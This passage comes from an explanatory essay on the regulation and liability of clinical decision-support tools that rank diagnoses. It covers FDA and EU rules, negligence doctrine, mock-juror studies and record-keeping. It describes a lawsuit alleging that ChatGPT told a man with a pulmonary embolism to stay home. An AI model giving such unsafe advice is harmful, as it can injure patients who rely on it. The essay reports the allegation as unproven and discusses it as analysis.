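Critics of the 2022 guidance objected on legal and practical grounds. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* argued that the FDA had added conditions inconsistent with the statute, including the requirement for more than one option. Covington suggests that the FDA relied heavily on the plural "recommendations" in the law. The plural is weak support for requiring a list, because software that gives one recommendation for each patient still gives recommendations. The insurer Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* reports that Senator Bill Cassidy also objected in April 2024 that the guidance departed from the Cures Act.

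The practical objection was that the rule forced developers to offer what the law firm Frier Levitt calls "artificial choice". If test results left only one plausible diagnosis, a developer who wanted the exemption still had to add others. Extra suggestions can distract people from a correct first answer, as in the image-labelling experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A doctor might also order a test for a diagnosis listed only to satisfy a regulator.

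An association of companies that make electronic health records also said that, in the vast majority of cases, clinicians review a single recommendation and make their own decision before acting on it (summarised in Latham & Watkins' *FDA Issues Updated Guidance Loosening Regulatory Approach to Certain Digital Health Tools*, 2026). That may be true, but it does not show that their review catches errors. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

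Others worry that the new policy will encourage over-reliance. Gonzalez and Newberger question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, because software that suggests likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has properly validated it. *Clinical Decision Support* (2026), on the personal blog DocNotes, raises the concern that the difference between supporting a doctor's judgment and shaping her decisions will become very thin as these systems improve.

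The FDA has also changed how it deals with automation bias. According to DLA Piper, the 2022 guidance discussed the problem mainly in connection with single outputs, while the 2026 guidance connects it to urgency and the level of automation. Cooley complains that the FDA still supports its concern with only one article, from 2004. The experiments with doctors described earlier are stronger evidence for the concern, though they did not test whether urgency makes the problem worse.

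Those experiments also do not establish that a list solves the problem, since physicians in the Japanese trial made commission errors with a list of ten. The 2022 rule was based on the assumption that a list protects a doctor's judgment, and the 2026 policy is based on the assumption that one answer is safe when the alternatives are poor. Both assumptions are plausible, but no one has tested either by giving doctors the same tool's output in both forms.

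### Who decides that only one option is appropriate

Covington and Latham & Watkins both point out that the FDA has not explained how to determine that only one option is clinically appropriate. The developer decides first, because a company that believes its software qualifies can sell it without submitting it to the FDA. The company can ask the agency for an opinion beforehand but does not have to. DLA Piper advises that the FDA may expect developers to keep evidence for showing a single recommendation.

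For each patient, however, the tool itself applies the rule, usually by comparing its own probabilities with a cut-off. An overconfident tool could therefore show single answers more often than a well-calibrated one, and its developer could claim the FDA's discretion for them. If the raw scores of the neural network described earlier were five times as large, its 54% for pneumonia, 30% for embolism and 16% for strain would become 95%, 5% and 0.2%. With a 10% cut-off, the tool would then show pneumonia alone, though the network had no more information about the patient.

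The doctor has the final say, but if the screen shows only pneumonia, she can't see what the tool rejected or how close the decision was. A developer could address this by adding a line such as "embolism considered, 5%", and by using past cases to check how often the single diagnosis was wrong and what those patients had instead. The FDA could also inspect records of this kind if it questioned the developer's claim.

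The rules may change again. Patients, health care providers and companies have sent the FDA hundreds of comments on generative AI in medical devices, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the agency to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The same argument would apply to the decision to show a single diagnosis, though the makers also have a commercial interest in that decision. Liability for harm to patients is a separate legal question.

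### The European Union

EU law has no equivalent of the US exemption for software that leaves the choice to a professional. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose disease in individual patients. Devices fall into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Rule 11 puts software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. The class is IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

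In the EU, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess any device in class IIa or above before its maker can sell it. A tool that ranks diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory values, which could be exempt in the United States, would therefore need this assessment. Makers also need a CE mark, like the one Prof. Valmed received, to sell a device in the EU.

Offering a list may still affect a tool's class. Guidance on Rule 11 from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group distinguishes software that diagnoses a disease from software that aids a professional in diagnosing it. In a critical situation, the guidance suggests class III for software that diagnoses and class IIb for software that aids. A maker could argue that a list of possible diagnoses is only an aid, but it could argue the same for a single suggestion that a doctor has to confirm. The argument therefore depends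 more on the tool's stated purpose than on how many diagnoses it shows.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device that a notified body must assess, as most AI tools for diagnosis are. Article 14 requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its suggestions. Hospitals that use the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

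These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act itself lists, which include the triage of emergency patients, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need outside assessment under other EU laws.

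The number of diagnoses a tool shows does not by itself determine whether it complies with Article 14. A ranked list could help a maker comply, because a doctor who sees embolism listed second can consider it before accepting pneumonia. The maker would still have to show that the doctor can recognise when the whole list is wrong.

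## Who answers for a wrong choice

Suppose the patient with chest pain has an embolism. Her doctor diagnoses pneumonia, prescribes antibiotics and sends her home, and the clot does lasting damage before anyone finds it. If the patient sues, the doctor will usually be the easiest defendant to hold liable and the tool's developer the hardest. The review *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that when AI only assists, most legal experts still hold the professional responsible for the final decision.

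Courts have decided few such cases. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from software, some of them outside medicine. None of the cases they describe involved a ranked list of diagnoses, so the rest of this section mostly applies general rules to a new kind of tool.

### What a claimant has to prove

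To win a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable care towards her, failed to meet the standard of care, and injured her as a result. Doctors clearly owe their patients this duty, so most disputes are about the other two points.

The standard of care is what a competent doctor would have done with the information available at the time. A wrong diagnosis is not negligent in itself. US courts traditionally looked at what other physicians customarily do, and some now ask what a reasonable physician would do. English law protects a doctor who followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, provided the opinion is logical. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, notes that English courts have been willing to question a doctor's failure to use an available test when even a small chance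 of serious harm made that failure indefensible. A doctor who sends home a patient with low oxygen and sharp chest pain without considering a clot could therefore have difficulty defending that decision.

A hospital may have to pay for the negligence of doctors it employs. It can also be negligent itself, for example by choosing an unsuitable tool or failing to update it.

The patient can sue the developer for negligence or under product liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for defects in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. Mello and Guha describe several obstacles. US courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product because it isn't a tangible object. Most states require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design existed. The patient must also explain how and why the software went wrong, which is difficult without being able to inspect how the model works.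 FDA clearance of certain devices also blocks some claims under state law, though a developer whose tool is exempt from device regulation would have no clearance to rely on.

A safer design may be easier to identify for a ranked list than for most AI. The patient could point to a lower cut-off for embolism, or a separate box for dangerous diseases, without explaining how the model works inside.

### The professional between the product and the patient

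Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine in the United States, a prescription drug maker that has adequately warned the doctor often does not also have to warn the patient, because the doctor is expected to use her own judgment. In a short online essay, *The clinical-decision-support liability question*, Jankowski (2024) applies the doctrine to diagnostic software and concludes that liability falls on the physician almost everywhere in the country.

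That is too broad, because the doctrine mainly concerns warnings. It is a weaker defense against a claim that the design was defective, and it helps only a maker whose warnings were adequate. Suppose a developer knows that its lists include embolism for only 40% of the patients who have one, but tells doctors only that overall coverage is 80%. The doctor then can't judge when to distrust the list, and the argument that she stood between the tool and the patient is much weaker.

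A contract can protect the developer in a similar way. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), physicians relied on a heart-screening program that classified a young adult as "normal" despite a family history of congenital heart defects. The patient died weeks later. According to Mello and Guha, the court sent to trial the claim that the physicians should have scrutinised the program's output or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the software licence gave physicians the final decision. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* advises developers to state in their marketing and training that a tool does not replace independent medical judgment. That statement is more convincing when the tool offers a ranked list, since the format leaves a choice to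 the doctor. But the patient in *Sampson* never saw the licence, and other courts have allowed negligence claims against developers to proceed.

New lawsuits involve chatbots that patients used without a doctor. Scott Winters, a pastor, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 21 July 2026 after a near-fatal pulmonary embolism. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT told him to stay in his recliner and not to treat his dizzy spells as serious until he had at least 8 to 10 more. His eight claims include defective design, failure to warn and practising medicine without a licence, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*. The allegations have not been proven. The case is now part of a group of suits over GPT-4o, which California has brought together in one court, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*.

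Winters used the chatbot with no professional involved, so a ruling for him would not remove that defence for a tool used by doctors. But it could make it easier to argue that an LLM is a product. Courts have disagreed on related points. Mello and Guha cite a non-medical case in which a court dismissed design claims on the grounds that algorithms aren't products and that liability might infringe free speech. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida rejected a free-speech defence for a chatbot's outputs in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death.

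Recent state laws mostly restrict what AI may do. ArentFox Schiff says Delaware's HB 191 and Tennessee's SB 1580 could apply to tools that diagnose or recommend treatment. Alabama's SB 63, in effect since 1 October, requires health insurers that use AI to approve treatment in advance to certify that they monitor its accuracy and that it doesn't discriminate. None of these laws settles how a doctor, a hospital and a developer should share the damages for a wrong choice from a list.

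### Five ways to miss the same embolism

In 2019, the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *JAMA* that US law shields physicians who follow the standard of care, whatever the AI recommends. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports their conclusion that the safest legal use of medical AI is to confirm a doctor's existing plan. They saw this as a problem because AI is most valuable when its suggestions differ from the doctor's plan. A doctor who used a ranked list only for confirmation would not benefit from any diagnosis on it that she had not considered.

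On their analysis, the doctor's legal position is much the same in all five cases below. If a competent doctor would have tested for embolism and she did not, she is liable whether the tool ranked it first or left it out. Mello, Guha and Berz give the tool's output more weight, because a claimant can also challenge her decision to follow or reject it.

| What the tool displayed | To show against the doctor | To show against the hospital | To show against the developer |
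|---|---|---|---|
| A list without embolism | A competent doctor would have considered embolism unaided | It should have known that the tool often missed embolism | A specific flaw kept embolism off the list |
| Embolism fourth, which she ignored | A competent doctor would have investigated it | It left her too little time or training to use the list | The layout made a dangerous disease easy to miss |
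| Embolism first, which she overruled | She had no good reason to reject it | It should have known that doctors were rejecting good suggestions | A flaw in the design led her to reject a correct suggestion |
| Pneumonia first, which she followed | She should also have investigated embolism | It encouraged doctors to accept the first item | A specific flaw made the order or percentages wrong |
| Pneumonia alone, which she followed | She should have thought of embolism herself | It chose a tool that hid alternatives without good reason | A safer design would have shown embolism |

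In every case the patient must also prove that the failure caused her injury. To win against the doctor, she has to show that prompt treatment would probably have prevented the injury. To win against the developer of a tool that omitted embolism, she must also show that the doctor would have acted on that suggestion if the tool had listed it. That isn't certain, since doctors sometimes reject correct suggestions, as they did in the Japanese trial.

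If the list omits embolism, the doctor's best argument is that the disease was hard to recognise. That argument is weak for this patient and would be stronger for a rare disease. The developer can argue that every useful list misses some diagnoses, so one omission does not prove a defect. The claim against the hospital would be strongest if the hospital had moved a tool calibrated in the emergency department to the surgical ward without checking it there.

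If embolism was fourth on the list, the doctor can no longer say that nothing alerted her to it. But she can't order a scan for every item on every list. A family doctor quoted in *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a UK survey, feared that patients would sue over "not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested". A fair judgment of her decision would depend on how likely and how dangerous embolism was, and how much a test would have burdened the patient. The developer can say that its tool named the right disease, but it may still be held responsible. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court upheld a claim that a confusing interface had led physicians to think they had scheduled medication when they had not. The patient could likewise argue that sorting by likelihood alone ranked the disease most likely to kill her too low.

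The doctor who overruled a correct first suggestion is in the most awkward position, but disagreeing with a tool is not in itself negligent. Berz argues that a doctor has a duty to follow AI only if its use was lawful, a body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) had endorsed it, and the doctor could understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. Even then, the doctor may reject the recommendation for a good reason, such as a recent scan that showed no clot. Under this test, a doctor would have no duty to follow the list of an unendorsed LLM that gives no usable reasons, however accurate it was on average.

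A doctor who accepted the top suggestion, pneumonia, would find it hard to justify doing nothing about a clot, because the list gave embolism a probability of about 30%. The probabilities also help the developer, because even if the tool is calibrated, about 47 of every 100 patients given a 53% probability of pneumonia will have a different diagnosis. The patient therefore needs evidence from many cases to show that the tool was at fault, for example that embolism proved correct far more often than the tool predicted.

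The patient has her strongest claim against the developer when the tool gives only one answer and it is wrong. The tool may have calculated a 30% chance of embolism and not shown it, though adding a second suggestion would have taken little effort. The doctor also had less information to base her judgment on, which weakens the developer's argument that she was an informed intermediary. The doctor would still have to explain why she didn't think of embolism herself.

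A hospital can use its contract with the developer to decide in advance who pays for mistakes. Mello and Guha suggest terms under which the developer covers errors in the tool's output and the hospital covers poor deployment or misuse. They think hospitals have the bargaining power to get these terms because many developers are competing for their business.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

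EU law is about to make claims against developers easier. A new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their laws, according to LexBlog's *EU member states begin rolling out new product liability rules* (2025, updated August 2026). CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* reports that the first did so around the start of the year. Progress elsewhere has been uneven, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* describes many countries as lagging.

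The patient would still have to prove that the tool was defective and that the defect harmed her, but she would have more help. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* explains that claimants can obtain evidence from the defendant, and that courts can in some cases presume a defect or a causal link unless the defendant disproves it. These rules matter most when the list omitted embolism or the tool showed only pneumonia, because the developer holds the data on what the tool calculated and how often it missed embolisms.

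The new rules cover products put into circulation after 8 December 2026. A developer that updates its model every few months may therefore face a dispute over which version the doctor used and when it went on the market. The directive leaves the doctor's own liability to national law. The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, but has withdrawn it.

### How jurors judge doctors who follow or reject AI

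Jurors decide many of the malpractice cases that go to trial in the United States, and their likely verdict affects what the parties accept in a settlement. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of about 2,000 US adults one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and the physician either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision, and the analysis kept the 1,356 who passed the comprehension and other checks.

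In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Average rating of the physician's decision | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted nonstandard advice | Rejected nonstandard advice |
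|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the German physicians' rating of accepted nonstandard advice, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

All four groups rated a physician who accepted standard advice higher than one who rejected it. When the advice was nonstandard, a physician who rejected it was not rated meaningfully higher than one who accepted it, even though rejecting it meant giving standard care. This goes against Price, Gerke and Cohen's prediction that following unusual advice would be the main legal risk. But the advantage of accepting standard advice fell from 1.90 points among US adults in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023, so the 2020 estimate may have been too high.

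Hindsight also affects these ratings. Since every patient came to harm, participants who read that the physician had rejected the advice also learned that the advice had been right. They read a short account of the case, with no expert witnesses and no discussion among jurors. The AI also gave only one recommendation, about a dose. A doctor who picks the third item on a list accepts one of the tool's suggestions but rejects its top choice, and these experiments can't show how jurors would judge her.

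In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The results here come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a page by AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI. For the brain bleed, 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable if an AI had flagged it, compared with 50.0% if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. When participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the 72.9% figure for the brain bleed fell to 48.8%.

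In a 2026 follow-up study, mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% blamed the radiologist when the scan was read once, after the AI had flagged it, and 53% did when the radiologist read it twice. AJMC (2026) cautions that the study can't predict real verdicts, and that nobody knows whether a second reading helps when the AI also misses the problem.

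### Whether a saved list makes overruling look worse

A saved list could count against the doctor if it contains the embolism she missed. In the 2025 experiment, the AI's correct flag raised the share of participants who blamed the radiologist by 23 percentage points in the bleed case and 15 in the cancer case. A list that omitted embolism might help her, much as the AI's failure helped the radiologist. The effect of listing the correct diagnosis fourth is unknown.

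Hindsight is a particular problem when the tool ranked the correct diagnosis low. Suppose a calibrated tool ranks embolism fourth, at 5%, for each of 1,000 patients. About 950 of them don't have an embolism, and their doctors were right to prefer another diagnosis. A lawsuit over a missed embolism can come only from the other 50. A juror who sees one saved list, with the correct answer on it, may think the doctor ignored an obvious warning.

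The same experiment suggests a remedy. A lawyer could tell the jury how often patients turn out to have an embolism when the tool gives it that rank and percentage, just as the researchers disclosed the AI's false alarms. This would let the jury judge the risk the doctor faced, but it would not excuse her, since a 5% chance of a deadly disease can still justify a test.

If doctors expect jurors to punish disagreement with the tool, they may follow it to protect themselves, or order tests for everything it lists. Either response would defeat the purpose of offering a choice. Deleting the list is also risky, because a court may hold the missing evidence against whoever should have kept it.

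### Choice, control and the moral crumple zone

Whoever pays for a wrong choice, people disagree about who deserves the blame. One view is that the doctor is responsible because she made the choice. She has the training, examined the patient and could have rejected every suggestion. Berz makes a related legal argument that a doctor who uses AI must still give reasons for her decision. Requiring reasons also helps the patient, who needs someone to explain what happened, and gives the doctor an incentive to keep thinking for herself.

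*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how that view can go wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take over amid confusing alarms. They pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it, and the plane hit the sea less than five minutes after the sensors froze. US news coverage concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, although the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, and Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on other planes.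 A US rule nonetheless makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. The licence in *Sampson* had a similar effect because it gave physicians the final decision.

Elish also gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The blame fell on the manufacturer because the technicians could not have known about the overdoses. Her argument is about public perceptions of blame more than legal liability, and she does not claim that every operator of an automated system is a scapegoat.

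The doctor in the example usually has more control than those pilots. There is often time to question or examine a patient with chest pain, and the doctor can think of embolism without the tool. If she had twenty minutes and a list with embolism second at 30%, the first view seems right, because she had the information and was free to act on it.

Time pressure affects who is to blame for a wrong choice. Suppose the hospital allows eight minutes per patient and the tool displays ten diagnoses, each of which takes a minute to weigh properly. Even if the list is excellent, the doctor doesn't have time to weigh every diagnosis on it. She made the choice, but much of the blame belongs to the managers who set the pace, especially if they bought the tool so that doctors would see more patients.

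A poor list also reduces her control, though how much depends on the disease. If the list omits embolism, a competent emergency doctor can still think of it herself, because it is a common danger. If the list omits a rare disease she has never seen, or shows one wrong answer with high confidence, her position is closer to that of the Therac-25 technicians. When the list is poor and she has no time, calling her the final decision-maker mainly protects the people who designed and bought the system.

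Elish's argument therefore fits only some of these cases. A licence clause doesn't distinguish between them, because it assigns the decision to the doctor whatever the conditions. Even when others should bear most of the blame and most of the cost, a doctor can still owe her patient an honest account of what happened.

### What to record

An investigator can separate these cases only if the hospital has kept the right evidence:

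- the findings the tool received, when staff recorded them, and any important ones it lacked
- the model version, with its prompt, cut-off and any documents it retrieved
- the list exactly as the doctor saw it, with the order, percentages, warnings and time
- the diagnoses she was considering before she saw the list
- her final choice and a brief reason, written at the time

The inputs show whether the tool failed or never received the decisive fact. The hospital must also save the list, because an LLM may produce a different one if an investigator reruns the prompt. The diagnosis the doctor wrote before seeing the list shows whether the tool changed her mind. If she switched from embolism to pneumonia after seeing it, the tool probably contributed to the error. If she overruled a correct suggestion, a note made at the time, such as "no clot on yesterday's scan", would support her far more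 convincingly than a reason she first gave after the patient sued.

Berz shows how missing records can affect an English case. In *Keefe*, an employer had failed to make compulsory noise measurements, so the court looked more favourably on the claimant's evidence. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, the court refused to do the same over a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. If a hospital had a clear duty to save the tool's output, losing that output would therefore be riskier.

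Once the relevant duties take effect, the EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for many lawsuits. Winters sued just over a year after his embolism, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had them. It would make more sense to keep the list of suggestions with the patient's medical record for as long as the patient can bring a claim.

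Developers need records too. National Law Review expects internal safety evaluations to be a major point of dispute in the ChatGPT cases. For a ranked-suggestion tool, the most useful evidence would be how often its list included each dangerous disease when the patient had it, and how often suggestions at each rank and percentage were correct. A hospital could collect the same figures from its own patients. It could then tell a court how often embolism had been the right diagnosis when the tool ranked it fourth, and might notice a dangerous pattern of misses before anyone sued.
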